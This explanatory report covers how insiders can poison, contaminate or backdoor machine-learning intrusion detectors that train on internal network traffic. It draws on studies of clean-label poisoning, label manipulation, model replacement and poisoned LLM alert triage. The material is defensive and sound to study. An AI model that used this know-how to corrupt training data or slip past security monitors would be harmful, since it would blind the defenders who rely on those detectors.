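# Insider threats to machine-learning pipelines that trust internal network traffic

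## How does a security model learn from internal traffic?

A network intrusion detection system is software that inspects the connections crossing an organisation's network and raises an alert when one looks like an attack. Many of these systems use machine learning. They build a model from past traffic and compare new traffic with it. The past traffic often comes from the network that the model will protect, so anyone with a foothold there contributes to the training data, whether an employee, a hijacked device or an intruder using a stolen account. Here, "insider" means any of these.

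The problem can arise without anyone planning it. In November 2023 the FBI called the electricity and water utility of Littleton, a small town in Massachusetts, to say it was one of about 200 victims of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that Microsoft has linked to the Chinese government. According to the American Public Power Association, the utility had started installing network sensors only a month or two before the call. The intruders had been inside since February, for more than 300 days according to SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days*. Federal officials then asked to watch them for about another month, so in all that time the sensors never recorded a day without intruders on the network. Dragos' *Hunting Active Threats in Littleton’s Grid*, the equipment vendor's own account, reports that analysts found movement between machines over remote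 desktop and Windows file sharing, both everyday tools of system administration.

No account suggests that a model at Littleton learned anything wrong, and the sensors helped responders trace the break-in. But a detector that learned normal traffic from those first weeks would have counted the intruders' sessions as normal, and might well have raised no alarm at later sessions of the same kind.

### Anomaly detectors and classifiers

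Older detection tools match traffic against signatures, which are handwritten patterns for known attacks. Learning systems mostly use one of two other methods.

An anomaly detector trains on traffic that its operators believe to be normal. It builds a baseline, a learned description of normal behaviour, and flags whatever falls outside it. It needs no examples of attacks, so it can catch new ones. *IDSForge* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually readable example, because its detector writes the baseline as ranges. Given an encrypted web connection with an average packet length of 512 bytes and 14 packets sent, the detector derives a rule that accepts average lengths between 430 and 610 bytes and packet counts between 9 and 22. Thousands of these rules, kept separately for each server, make up the baseline. A connection that fits none of its server's rules triggers an alert.

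The method assumes that its training data contains only benign connections, and it draws a box around each one. If an intruder's connection is in that data, it gets a box too. The boxes are deliberately loose, because users will always visit pages that the training data missed, so the intruder's box would also cover close variants of that connection.

A classifier trains on labeled records, usually marked "benign" or "malicious", and learns a boundary between the classes. Classifiers do well on the kinds of attack in their training data and often poorly on new kinds. An insider can make traffic normal to an anomaly detector by getting it into the training pool, but a classifier learns that traffic as benign only if an analyst or an automatic rule has labeled it benign.

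### Why the models keep retraining

Networks change too much for a security model to be trained only once, even if training is when the model is exposed. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (Azizi, Okui and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier that identifies which of 21 types of smart device (speakers, cameras, plugs and so on) produced a given connection, rather than detecting attacks. Trained on traffic from the last three months of 2021, it reached an F1 score of 0.974, on a scale where 1 means no missed and no false identifications. The team then left it unchanged for two years. Its accuracy declined from about the middle of 2022, as firmware and software updates altered how the devices communicated. Eleven of the 21 device types became steadily harder to recognise, six held up, and four became harder to recognise but later recovered.

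Retraining every week on all the new traffic, correctly labelled, removed almost all of the loss. But it required about 33,000 labels a week for a laboratory with 21 types of device, which Azizi and colleagues call prohibitive in practice. A company network produces far more traffic, so people can check only a small fraction of a model's training data. The rest gets its label from a rule or from the assumption that last month's traffic was harmless.

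Attack detectors have the same trouble, because new services, user habits and forms of attack make traffic differ from what the model learned. Usually, a monitor compares recent traffic with older traffic and raises a drift alarm when they differ, and the system then retrains and installs the new model. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, object that the alarm shows only that something changed, not that the new model is better than the old one. They treat replacing the model as a security decision because the detector is responsible for catching every later attack. In some of their controlled tests, the updated detector did worse than the old one, which they attribute to giving the new model a quarter of the training data or making it reuse the old model's input scaling. But in all thirteen replays of real traffic in its original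 order, always installing the update did at least as well as never updating. The study is about drift rather than sabotage, but it suggests that freezing the model is a poor way to avoid possible manipulation, because the frozen model would fairly predictably get worse at detecting attacks.

### From a connection to a deployed detector

The training pipeline turns traffic into a working model. A sensor records the traffic in a log store. The pipeline then extracts features, adds labels and trains the model, before saving it in a model store and deploying it as the detector.

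The sensor watches the network and writes a short record of each connection. A widely used one is Zeek, a free monitoring tool formerly called Bro. The manual page on Zeek's *conn.log*, the file that holds these records, explains two of them, both from 5 June 2020:

| Field | First record | Second record |
|---|---|---|
| Start (UTC) | 14:39:59.306 | 14:39:59.430 |
| From | 192.168.4.76, port 36844 | 192.168.4.76, port 46378 |
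| To | 192.168.4.1, port 53 | 31.3.245.133, port 80 |
| Protocol | UDP, DNS (name lookup) | TCP, HTTP (web) |
| Duration | 0.067 seconds | 0.254 seconds |
| Payload bytes sent / received | 62 / 141 | 77 / 295 |
| Packets sent / received | 2 / 2 | 6 / 4 |
| Connection state | SF (normal start and end) | SF (normal start and end) |

A model that learns only from connection records has no access to the content of the traffic. The records list which machines communicated, when, for how long, by what protocol and how much data they exchanged. In the manual's example, they show that a machine looked up a name and, an eighth of a second later, fetched something from a web server. Identifying the second connection as a request to testmyids.com, made with the command-line tool curl, requires the captured packets.

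The records go into a log store, a database that keeps them for weeks or months. A program then turns them into features, the numbers the model takes as input. Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, use a common scheme. They group connections by 30-second window, internal machine and destination port, and for each group compute the number of connections by protocol and by connection state, along with the sum, minimum and maximum of bytes, packets and duration. For each machine and window, they also count the distinct external addresses and distinct destination ports. The two records above would become two rows, one for port 53 and one for port 80, with one connection in each. The machine's totals for that window would be one external address and two ports. If the machine had opened forty more web connections in the same window, the port-80 row would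 have a count of 41 and would not show any connection individually. An insider who can only send extra traffic can therefore still change the numbers in a row that also includes legitimate traffic.

A classifier then needs labels. *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026) describes a typical arrangement for a SIEM, a central system that collects an organisation's security logs. Analysts add labelled events to a shared store or correct existing labels. Each day the system tests its models against that store, and if average accuracy has fallen below 90%, it trains new models on the same store and deploys them. Because the same labels are used for testing and training, wrong labels could lower the measured accuracy, trigger retraining and then shape the new models.

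An anomaly detector can start without labelled data, but people usually end up labelling its alerts. In IDSForge, operators mark false alarms, and once a server's false-alarm rate passes a set threshold, the system retrains on those cases and redraws the server's boxes. Retraining lets the detector adapt to new but harmless behaviour. However, an analyst who wrongly dismisses an alert about an intruder helps to widen the baseline to include the intruder's behaviour.

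Training then produces a model, which is kept in a model store until the organisation installs it. Some models are neural networks, which are large files of numbers that nobody can usefully read. IDSForge instead compiles its baseline into rules for Suricata, a standard detection engine. Fu and colleagues count it as an advantage that operators can audit, edit or remove each rule, but this is an advantage only if nobody else can do so.

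### Poisoning, contamination and evasion

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST (2025)) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data, by inserting or modifying records. The attacker wants the trained model to make mistakes that benefit them. The model may miss a particular intrusion, or it may raise so many false alarms that the detector becomes useless, which NIST classifies as an attack on availability. NIST dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against systems that generated signatures for computer worms, followed by attacks on spam filters in 2008.

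Contamination is the presence of attack traffic in data labelled or assumed to be normal. It requires no intent. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, list some ordinary causes, such as a missing label, a recorded attack period slightly misaligned with the data, or a careless merge of two exports. An intruder whose activity is recorded by the sensors, as at Littleton, contaminates the data even without thinking about the model. An insider can also poison a baseline without contaminating it, by adding odd but harmless traffic that makes later odd traffic look routine. A search of the training data would then find no attack, because it contains none.

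A backdoor is a narrower kind of poisoning in which the model behaves normally except on inputs that carry a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In early experiments on image recognition, the trigger was a small patch of bright pixels. On a network, it has to be a pattern of connections that real machines can produce. Ordinary accuracy tests miss a backdoor because the test data does not contain the trigger. The attacker has to act twice, first on the training data and later by putting the trigger into the traffic they want the detector to pass. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require both steps.

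In clean-label poisoning, the attacker supplies training data but does not control its labels. Severi and colleagues assume this throughout their study, and also assume that the attacker can add traffic to the network but cannot alter or delete what others send. They reason that companies increasingly vet the code, infrastructure and outside models they use in training, but still have to take in data. An attacker who controls one ordinary office computer and has no access to the log store has roughly these capabilities. The restriction on labels doesn't matter if the model is an anomaly detector, because everything in the training pool counts as normal.

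In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the training data alone and changes the attack traffic until the trained model lets it through, for instance by keeping a transfer within the byte counts that the baseline allows. An evasive connection gets one attack past the detector, whereas a poisoned model keeps making the same mistake for anyone whose traffic happens to fit it, until somebody retrains the model on better data.

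### An invented network of 2,000 machines

How much of the training data one insider supplies depends on what the model covers. A hypothetical organisation has 2,000 machines, each responsible for 5,000 connection records a day, for a total of 10 million records a day. Every week it retrains its detector on the last 28 days of records, 280 million in all, so each record is used in four successive trainings. The 28-day window is realistic, since Microsoft gives 7 to 21 days as the typical training period for one family of anomaly rules in Sentinel, its security-monitoring product.

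One machine supplies 140,000 of the 280 million records, or 0.05%. An insider who wanted to supply 1% of the data at normal volumes would need twenty machines. A single machine sending ten times its usual traffic would supply just under 0.5%, but the increase would be conspicuous.

Many detectors, however, learn several baselines rather than a single one for the whole network. Sentinel also compares each user or machine with its own history and with a group of its peers. When a baseline is built from one machine's history alone, that machine supplies all the data, so whoever controls it decides what the detector learns as normal. IDSForge's baselines fall between these two scopes, with one per server. If ten machines use a server about equally, each supplies about a tenth of the data for that server's baseline. Narrow baselines make smaller changes in behavior detectable because a single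 machine's habits are steadier than a whole network's, but they also let an insider supply a larger share of the training data.

How long an intruder goes unnoticed matters as much as the number of machines. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the yearly review of break-ins by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, puts the median time before anyone notices an intruder at 14 days. On one machine in the invented network, that would cover half of the 28-day window. For espionage cases, and for North Koreans who get themselves hired as remote IT workers, the median is 122 days. Such an intruder fills the window after four weeks and stays for about thirteen more retrainings, all on data with no clean day. Older logs may not help, because Kutscher describes 90 days as the standard retention period, and by day 122 everything in a 90-day store dates from after the break-in.

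## Why is internal traffic assumed to be clean?

An organisation that trains a detector on its own logs usually assumes that nobody was attacking it when it recorded them, but it rarely has evidence for this. The assumption comes from an old idea of how to secure a network, training methods that need normal data, the price of labels, how researchers build datasets, and how vendors ship products. These origins are largely unrelated, so removing one leaves the rest in place.

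### The perimeter

For a long time, organisations secured their networks mainly at the edge. A firewall separated the internal network from the internet, and anyone who had logged in on the inside could reach a wide range of systems. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), guidance written for the US standards institute NIST, compares the trusted zone behind the firewall to an airport boarding area, where everyone is trusted because they have been screened once. US government agencies followed the same principle under the federal Trusted Internet Connections programme, which had them consolidate and monitor their external connections. The programme's first two versions assumed that the internal network could be trusted.

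Perimeter firewalls are known to do little against attacks that start inside the network. Rose and colleagues say that intruders moving from machine to machine are one of the biggest challenges for federal agencies.

The perimeter model also affects training data. If the firewall keeps attackers out, all the traffic that sensors record inside the network comes from legitimate users, and the organisation has an unlimited free supply of normal examples. But organisations buy anomaly detectors because some attackers get past the firewall, and when that happens, the training data can include the attackers' traffic as examples of normal behaviour.

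### Methods that need normal data

Even without a perimeter, most anomaly detectors would have to assume that internal traffic is clean, because they learn only from normal examples. The training set that Fu and colleagues specify has no attack labels, so no one can confirm from the data alone that the traffic is benign.

Researchers have long known that the assumption of attack-free traffic is unrealistic. In their survey *Machine Learning Applications in Misuse and Anomaly Detection*, Sen and Mehtab (2020) call it "utopian" for any network connected to the internet. They explain that it is appealing because training on normal traffic alone can make a detector significantly more accurate.

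*Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Nkashama, Soltani and colleagues, 2022) states that training pipelines for anomaly detection are run on the assumption that their data is clean, and that people do not always check this because checking a large dataset takes substantial resources. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group at the University of Sherbrooke, reports that practitioners still typically rely on this assumption and that it is still frequently false. It adds that many methods built to withstand contamination require the contaminated fraction of the data to be known, which hardly anyone can estimate in a live network.

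In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to what it has already seen than at finding new things. Using it to find new attacks depends on a closed-world assumption that the examples of normal traffic cover everything normal, so anything else must be an attack. Real traffic is far too varied for that assumption to hold. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) still cites this weakness as the central failure of learned anomaly detectors, arguing that models trained on benchmark data rarely cope with the diversity of real networks.

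Sommer and Paxson mostly complain that training data leaves out harmless traffic, which causes false alarms. Contamination is the opposite error, in which the data includes traffic that does not belong there. The obvious way to capture more of what users legitimately do is to collect traffic for longer, but this makes contamination more likely. An operator who collects three months of traffic instead of one has three times as long in which to record an intruder's traffic as well.

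### The price of checking

A classifier would not need a pool of purely normal traffic, but Sen and Mehtab report that the labels it learns from are very hard to get, because attack records are a tiny minority and normal behaviour keeps changing. Even the small smart-device laboratory described earlier needed thousands of labels a week.

Automated screening of the data runs into what the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson called the base-rate fallacy. When attacks are rare, even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* puts the result at thousands of false alarms a day for a false-positive rate of 1%. In the invented network of 2,000 machines, the training window holds 280 million records. Suppose that one in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and that a screening tool catches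 all 28,000 of these but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless records. Analysts would then have to look through about 2.8 million harmless records, roughly a hundred for each hostile one, and repeat much of that work at every retraining. Few security teams could do this, so they often assume the data is clean because they lack the budget to check it.

### Laboratory data

In many of the experiments behind these detectors, the assumption holds because the researchers made sure it did. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a detector for smart devices that trains only on benign traffic. The team ran all the attacks itself. After a long benign phase, it attacked at 1, 10 and 100 packets per second, pausing after each attack to keep its after-effects out of the next phase. A program logged when every attack started and ended. This careful setup was necessary to measure how many attacks the detector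 caught. But a company has no such log for its own network, and the results are little evidence of how well the detector would work without one.

Most researchers download a labeled public dataset instead of building a laboratory. *What Does Normal Even Mean?* (2025) looks at three of the most widely used, each of which puts all harmless traffic, such as email, browsing and streaming, into a single "normal" class. In an informal review of papers and guides that used such datasets, all but one treated the labels as correct.

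Some of these datasets are very different from an office network. Nkashama and colleagues tested on three simulated datasets. One, KDDCUP, was already about twenty years old, and 80% of its records were attacks. Since this kind of detector relies on normal traffic being the majority, they swapped the labels, so in that test the detectors learned simulated attack traffic as "normal". This is a fair test of whether an algorithm can learn a majority and pick out a minority, but it cannot show how much hostile activity there is in a real organisation's ordinary traffic. Real recordings would be better evidence and are easy enough to make, but Sen and Mehtab point out that they may be too privacy-sensitive to publish.

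### Learning periods

Commercial products also rely on this assumption in live networks. Microsoft's Defender for IoT monitors operational technology (OT), the equipment that runs factories and utilities. According to Microsoft's *Create a learned baseline of OT alerts*, the product's sensor starts in learning mode as soon as someone connects it and signs in. Any activity it regularly detects in this mode becomes part of the baseline. Learning mode turns off automatically when the amount of newly detected traffic falls, typically two to six weeks after installation. After that, any activity that differs from the baseline triggers an alert.

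The sensor still raises alerts for security incidents during those weeks, and Microsoft tells operators to review them and mark as learned only the activity they recognise as authorised. Another version of the documentation describes an intermediate stage in which Microsoft phases in alerts about policy violations, and says the sensor may extend the learning period if traffic changes a lot.

Learning ends when the traffic stops being new, whether or not it is safe. An intruder who arrived before the sensor and uses the same few connections every day adds nothing new after the first week or so. Nobody has established that traffic is safe because it raised no alert during the learning period, yet Microsoft's training page *End learning mode after you create a baseline* describes the result as a baseline of "safe" network traffic. At Littleton, a six-week learning period would have fallen entirely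 within the break-in.

These periods have a practical defence. A new sensor has no data about the network, and if it raised an alert for every unfamiliar connection until somebody approved it, most customers would probably turn the sensor off.

### Trust in logs and in insiders

Two recent security designs state their trust assumptions unusually clearly, and both run into trouble with insiders.

*MirGuard* (Sang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) detects intrusions from a computer's audit logs. It turns the logs into a provenance graph, which shows which programs accessed which files or network connections. "Provenance" here refers to activity on the machine, not to where training data came from. The paper assumes that the operating system, auditing software and analysis tools work correctly from installation onwards, and that existing systems guarantee the integrity of the logs. It describes the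 assumption about the software as standard for detectors of this kind. But it goes further than the earlier attack studies it builds on by letting the attacker insert misleading activity into the logs used for training.

These two positions are compatible if integrity means only that the log faithfully records what happened. An attacker with a foothold on the machine can do things just to have them recorded, and an accurate log will record them. Similarly, an untampered record of network traffic is good evidence that a machine made a connection, but it doesn't show why. Protecting the logs is still worthwhile, because an attacker who could rewrite them would have far more freedom, but it doesn't make their contents representative of normal use.

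Roy and Basu (2026), in *MemSentry*, put a number on trust. Their system guards the memory of AI agents, meaning the notes that a software agent stores and consults in later tasks. It does not guard training data, but it shows exactly what happens to a risk calculation when insiders start with full trust. Each proposed note gets a trust value T for its source: 0 for an unverified outsider, 0.5 for a verified outsider or an unverified insider, and 1 for a verified insider. With the weights from their experiments, the risk score is:

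R = 0.25 (1 − T) + 0.30 s + 0.20 a + 0.15 d + 0.10 r

Here s is how dangerous the content looks, a is the share of the affected systems (weighted by importance) that the writer lacks permission for, d is the predicted damage to security, and r is the share of all systems affected. Each runs from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.70 or more sends the note to quarantine automatically.

For a verified insider, the first term is zero, and so is the predicted damage d, because its formula contains the factor 1 − T. The remaining weights add up to 0.60, so a verified insider cannot reach 0.70, no matter what the note contains or how few permissions the writer has.

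Roy and Basu tested this with 1,000 scenarios generated by GPT-4, including 300 attacks, and varied the insider's permissions from none to all. The system did not automatically quarantine an attack at any permission level. They say they deliberately designed it to send dangerous content from an insider to a human reviewer instead. That is reasonable if staff often have legitimate reasons to make sensitive changes, but it works only if the system detects the dangerous content. They tried four text classifiers for this. When the insider had full permissions, the best classifier sent 91% of the security-sensitive notes to review and the worst sent under 3%. In a separate test with 20 closely worded scenarios, two notes deserved quarantine. With two of the four classifiers, the system accepted both notes without review.

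A training pipeline that accepts internal logs without checking them in effect gives every machine a T of 1, usually with no reviewer involved.

### Rare attacks and chosen ones

People have some reason to assume clean data, since nearly all traffic on most networks is probably harmless on most days. Detectors that group unlabelled traffic into clusters explicitly depend on this. Sen and Mehtab assume that the vast majority of traffic is normal and a tiny minority is attacks, so they treat small clusters as suspicious. Some detectors also tolerate a fair amount of contamination. When Nkashama and colleagues added attack records equal to 12%, one of the six detectors they tested performed almost as well as before on one dataset, though noticeably worse on the other two. Cleaning also takes labour, and a strict filter removes rare but legitimate activity, such as a yearly audit, which the detector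 will then report as an attack. Masakuna and colleagues knowingly accept that loss.

*BARS* (2026), a method for reducing false alarms, excludes attackers who can poison the training data and considers only known families of attack, on the grounds that most malicious traffic observed in practice belongs to those families. This is a legitimate way to limit a study, but the observed attacks are a weaker guide to what is in a company's logs, because they would not include traffic that every detector has learned to ignore.

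The larger problem is that attack records are likely to be few and scattered only if they end up in the data by chance. A model that follows the majority will mostly ignore such records, but an insider can choose how many there are and where they go. A nearest-neighbour detector, for example, judges a new record by its distance from the k most similar records in the training data. Sen and Mehtab note that it works only if k is larger than the number of times an anomaly occurs there. In one experiment they review, k was 5. Stray attacks might well occur fewer than five times, but someone who makes the same odd connection every day for a week reaches that number, and none of those connections has to be harmful or large.

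A low average across the network also doesn't protect a baseline built from a single machine's history. Even when a model covers the whole network, a small share of poisoned records may be enough for some attacks. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, planted backdoors by poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data. In the invented network, that would be 2,800 records, a little over half of what one machine produces in a day. The attacker would still have to get the right kind of records into the data, but could easily produce enough of them.

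Assuming clean data is fairly reasonable for a large network with no determined attacker inside it. The assumption is weakest when the baseline is small, the learning period is short or an intruder stays for months, which is also when an organisation most needs its detector to work.

### What zero trust leaves open

The main alternative to the perimeter model is zero trust. John Kindervag coined the term while at the research firm Forrester, but the idea is older. An organisation using zero trust assumes that an attacker is already on its network and trusts that network no more than anyone else's. As Rose and colleagues describe it, a user who wants to open a database has to pass a checkpoint placed as close to the database as possible. A policy engine decides whether to allow the session, based on the user's identity, the state of the device and what the job requires. The user needs separate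 permission for each system.

The engine can also use past behaviour. Rose and colleagues give the example of a human-resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day. If the account suddenly requests more than 100, or starts making requests at night, the system can send an alert.

Zero trust should indirectly help protect training data, because a hijacked machine that can open sessions with only three servers cannot add normal-looking sessions to the baselines of the other fifty. But the policy engine decides whether a user may make a connection, without assessing whether that connection is a fair example of normal behaviour. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with valid credentials, or a malicious employee, may still reach whatever the account is allowed to reach. If an intruder uses the stolen human-resources account to open 30 records a day, every request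 can pass and will be logged. The guidance recommends that organisations collect as much information as they can about traffic and access requests and use it to improve their policies.

The behavioural check also needs a baseline. Rose and colleagues suggest running a new zero-trust deployment in reporting-only mode for a while so that the organisation can learn what normal activity looks like. The system would grant most requests but still refuse those that fail multi-factor authentication or come from known hostile addresses. The leniency is reasonable because first drafts of access policies tend to lock out people who need to get in. But an intruder who already holds a working account during this learning period becomes part of the baseline, as they would with Microsoft's sensor.

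The same guidance warns that stored traffic records will attract attackers, who could read them to learn how the network is built, and it recommends the most restrictive access policies for the records. Those policies can keep an intruder from reading the logs, but the intruder can still add to them by sending traffic from any machine that has permission to do so.

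## What can someone inside the network do to the training data?

An insider's influence on a model depends mostly on which parts of the training pipeline they can reach. Anyone on the network can send traffic that the pipeline will collect. Influencing labels usually takes some contact with the security team, and changing stored data or replacing the model takes permissions that most staff don't have.

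### Where insiders start

An employee starts with a computer, an account and a legitimate reason to use both, and knows what ordinary work looks like. Most employees have no access to the pipeline, but a security analyst labels its data and a data engineer may be able to rewrite it. Contractors' access varies just as much. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026), which tests a defence on intrusion detectors, considers an attacker who infiltrates or bribes an outside firm that labels data. Someone at such a firm could change labels without any other access to the client's systems.

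An intruder with a stolen account can do whatever its owner could, but has to learn the owner's routine by watching. A compromised device, such as a camera or a factory sensor, can usually send only a few kinds of message. Software agents may start with much broader access. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems last revised in July 2026, warns that AI agents commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts. An agent that runs retraining jobs could misuse access that few employees have.

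### Append access

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) distinguish attackers with "write" permission, who can manipulate the training data directly, from those with only "append" permission, who have to mislead the learning algorithm by sending new data. The detector they studied averages past traffic and flags anything too far from the average. It takes in new data without verification, so anyone who can send traffic to the protected server can shift the average without altering stored records.

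Append access, the ability to add records to the training data, matters most because an insider can use it without breaching the pipeline. The sensor records the insider's connections, the log store keeps them and the training job reads them, all as designed. An organisation can't revoke this access without taking the insider's machine off the network, because any machine that does useful work produces records. *WAPP* (2026), a paper on a web firewall that learns its rules from live traffic, concludes that "the training population becomes part of the attack surface".

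Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) write in NIST's taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2) that poisoning is difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs control over the training process. But in all the real incidents they list, the attackers relied on append access, simply sending data to systems that kept learning from what they received. Users fed abuse to Microsoft's Tay chatbot, spammers sent millions of emails to skew Gmail's filter, and someone uploaded altered ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a file-scanning service. The attackers were outsiders, and none of the targets was a network detector, so the incidents are only indirect evidence about insiders.

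### Influence over labels

Many security teams reuse their analysts' decisions as training labels. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to close false alarms automatically. It learns from analysts' routine decisions to dismiss or escalate alerts at a large company. The system may deploy new instructions only if they catch every alert in the learning set that the analysts escalated. Among the sets of instructions that pass, it picks the most accurate.

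This rule requires the system to catch only the threats that the analysts recognised. In one of the four scenarios, nine of the 100 alerts in the learning set were threats. If an insider had persuaded an analyst to dismiss one of the nine, the rule would have required the system to catch only the other eight, and closing the ninth would have counted as correct. Chen and colleagues do include spot checks of automatically closed alerts, which might reveal the mistake later.

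*Adversarial vs behavioural-based defensive AI with joint, continual and active learning* (2020) describes an older design in which analysts also mark every alert. When similar false alarms accumulate, the system adds them to the training data. It puts behaviour that is dangerous but permitted, such as an administrator's work, in a separate store of authorised anomalies. Both features save analysts from repeatedly dismissing the same alerts, but they also give an insider with a believable explanation a way to influence the detector.

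An attacker can sometimes influence labels without dealing with any person. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) examines malware classifiers that take their labels from antivirus products. Small changes to a malicious file can flip the antivirus verdict to benign while leaving the file much the same to the classifier, which then trains on the wrong label. A network pipeline that labels traffic with automatic rules probably has the same weakness wherever the rules miss an attack.

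### Write access and the finished model

An insider with write access can change or delete stored records, flip labels or edit the code that computes features. Editing the code could have the widest effect. If the code no longer counted one machine's connections, every model trained afterwards would lack information about that machine, even though the raw logs remained correct.

Ozbek and colleagues compared adding records with altering them, using eleven anomaly detectors trained on data from a water-treatment testbed. Adding recorded attacks to the normal data did much more damage than adding random noise to stored normal records. However, the noise was modest and untargeted, so we can infer little from the result about what a person could do by choosing the changes. Anyone with write access can usually add records too.

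How long the damage lasts depends on where the corrupted data is stored. In the hypothetical network of 2,000 machines, a falsified log record would stay in the training window for four weekly retrainings. Some detectors also keep a replay buffer, a store of old examples that they revisit at each update to avoid forgetting them. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that such a detector trusts this buffer at every future update, so a single corruption persists from one update to the next.

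An insider who replaces the trained model can choose its behaviour directly instead of influencing it through data. In a rule-based detector such as IDSForge, the change could be as small as widening one range. If the pipeline trains a new model from scratch every week, the replacement lasts a week at most unless the insider repeats the swap. If each new model starts from the old one, the change may last longer. Vassilev and colleagues cite backdoors designed to survive some kinds of further training.

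### How the standard categories fit

Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities, most of which correspond to a part of the pipeline. "Source code control" covers the learning algorithm and the outside libraries it uses, and "model control" covers the model's parameters. "Label limit" is a restriction, describing attackers who can't choose the labels of their data. "Testing data control" means shaping the deployed model's inputs, which any insider can do by choosing what to send. "Query access" means submitting inputs and seeing the model's outputs.

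The remaining category, "training data control", covers both inserting and modifying training samples, so it combines append access with write access. MITRE's catalogue entry, Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020), is broader and includes adding, removing or changing samples, altering labels, and manipulating feedback or data collection. A separate entry, Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018), covers changes to the model itself. These categories are useful for reporting incidents. However, a defender who plans only by them could overlook that file permissions stop an insider from tampering with stored records but not from adding traffic.

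The table separates the kinds of access and adds two worked cases. Controls in quotation marks are MITRE's names.

| Access | What the insider needs | Trace left | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append: send traffic that sensors record | Any monitored machine or account | The traffic records, under the insider's address or account | "Sanitize Training Data"; a cap on each source's share |
| Labels: get activity marked harmless | An analyst's role, or an analyst who accepts an explanation | Closed alerts and the names of those who closed them | A second reviewer for decisions that enter training |
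| Write: change logs, labels, features or code | Permissions on the log store or code repository | Access logs, version history, changed checksums | "Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest"; "Maintain AI Dataset Provenance" |
| Model: replace the trained detector | Permissions on the model store or deployment system | A model that matches no recorded training run | "Verify AI Artifacts"; "Validate AI Model" |
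| **Worked case:** employee in accounts (append, some influence on labels) | One office computer and a plausible story | Unusual transfers from one machine; an analyst's note | A per-machine cap, which fails if the baseline covers only that machine; a second reviewer |
| **Worked case:** compromised water-level sensor (append only) | Control of the sensor or its cable | Readings that drift away from related measurements | Comparison with independent instruments |

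The traces help only if the organisation keeps them somewhere the insider can't edit. Checksums reveal whether a file has changed, but they don't help against append access. If the pipeline computes a checksum after the insider's traffic arrives, the checksum will include that traffic and the file will pass every later check.

### The employee and the sensor

The employee works in the accounts department of the invented network. Their computer supplies 0.05% of the data for a network-wide model but all the data for its own baseline. If several weeks of unusually large but harmless transfers enter that baseline, a later theft of the same size may look routine. An early transfer might raise an alert, but the analyst will probably ask the employee about it and close the alert if the answer sounds reasonable. The employee can therefore influence some labels without having any role in the pipeline.

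The sensor case comes from *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021). In the paper's example, an attacker wants to make a water tank overflow by having the sensor report a low level when the tank is full. The detector would normally flag that reading, so the attacker first uses false readings to change what the detector learns as normal. The attacker controls only what the sensor reports and can't reach the protected network that connects the controller to the operators' computers.

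The logs accurately describe real connections the employee made. The sensor's readings are false before anyone records them, and the controller and the detector receive the same false values, so comparing their data would reveal no discrepancy. A second sensor may not help either. Kravchik and colleagues argue that backup sensors protect against faults rather than deliberate attacks, because they usually share the first one's location, protection and supplier.

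### What the insider wants

Kloft and Laskov consider an attacker who wants the detector to accept one particular attack that it would otherwise flag. Vassilev and colleagues class this as an integrity violation, in which the model makes the errors that the attacker wants. They describe targeted poisoning as notoriously hard to defend against. It changes the model's answers on only a few inputs, so average accuracy may stay almost the same.

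An insider who plans to stay may want a model to keep treating their malicious activity as harmless. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, produced this effect for a user called Alice. They trained two small language models to sort security alerts, using 1,000 synthetic alerts plus 100 malicious ones from Alice that they had labelled benign. Both models then classified all of Alice's malicious test alerts as benign. When trained on clean data, Llama missed 20% of these alerts and Qwen missed 71%, so Qwen's result is weak evidence that the poisoning worked.

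The exception was not well hidden, because Llama's overall accuracy was 82.7%, compared with 96% after clean training. A team with a clean version for comparison would probably notice the gap. But the model scored only 18% before any training, so a team that knew only that figure would see a large improvement. In Karlsen and Eilertsen's scenario, the poisoned model comes from outside the organisation, but an insider who controlled the labels could create the same exception.

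An insider may also want to cause so many false alarms that people stop trusting the detector. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early attack on spam filters that used real spam containing long runs of words from legitimate email. The filters learned to associate those words with spam and rejected more legitimate messages. The training labels were correct, so checking them would not have revealed the attack. MITRE's catalogue entry on security monitoring, *Poison AI/ML Training for Evasion*, covers both detectors that learn to treat attacks as normal and detectors that learn to flag harmless activity.

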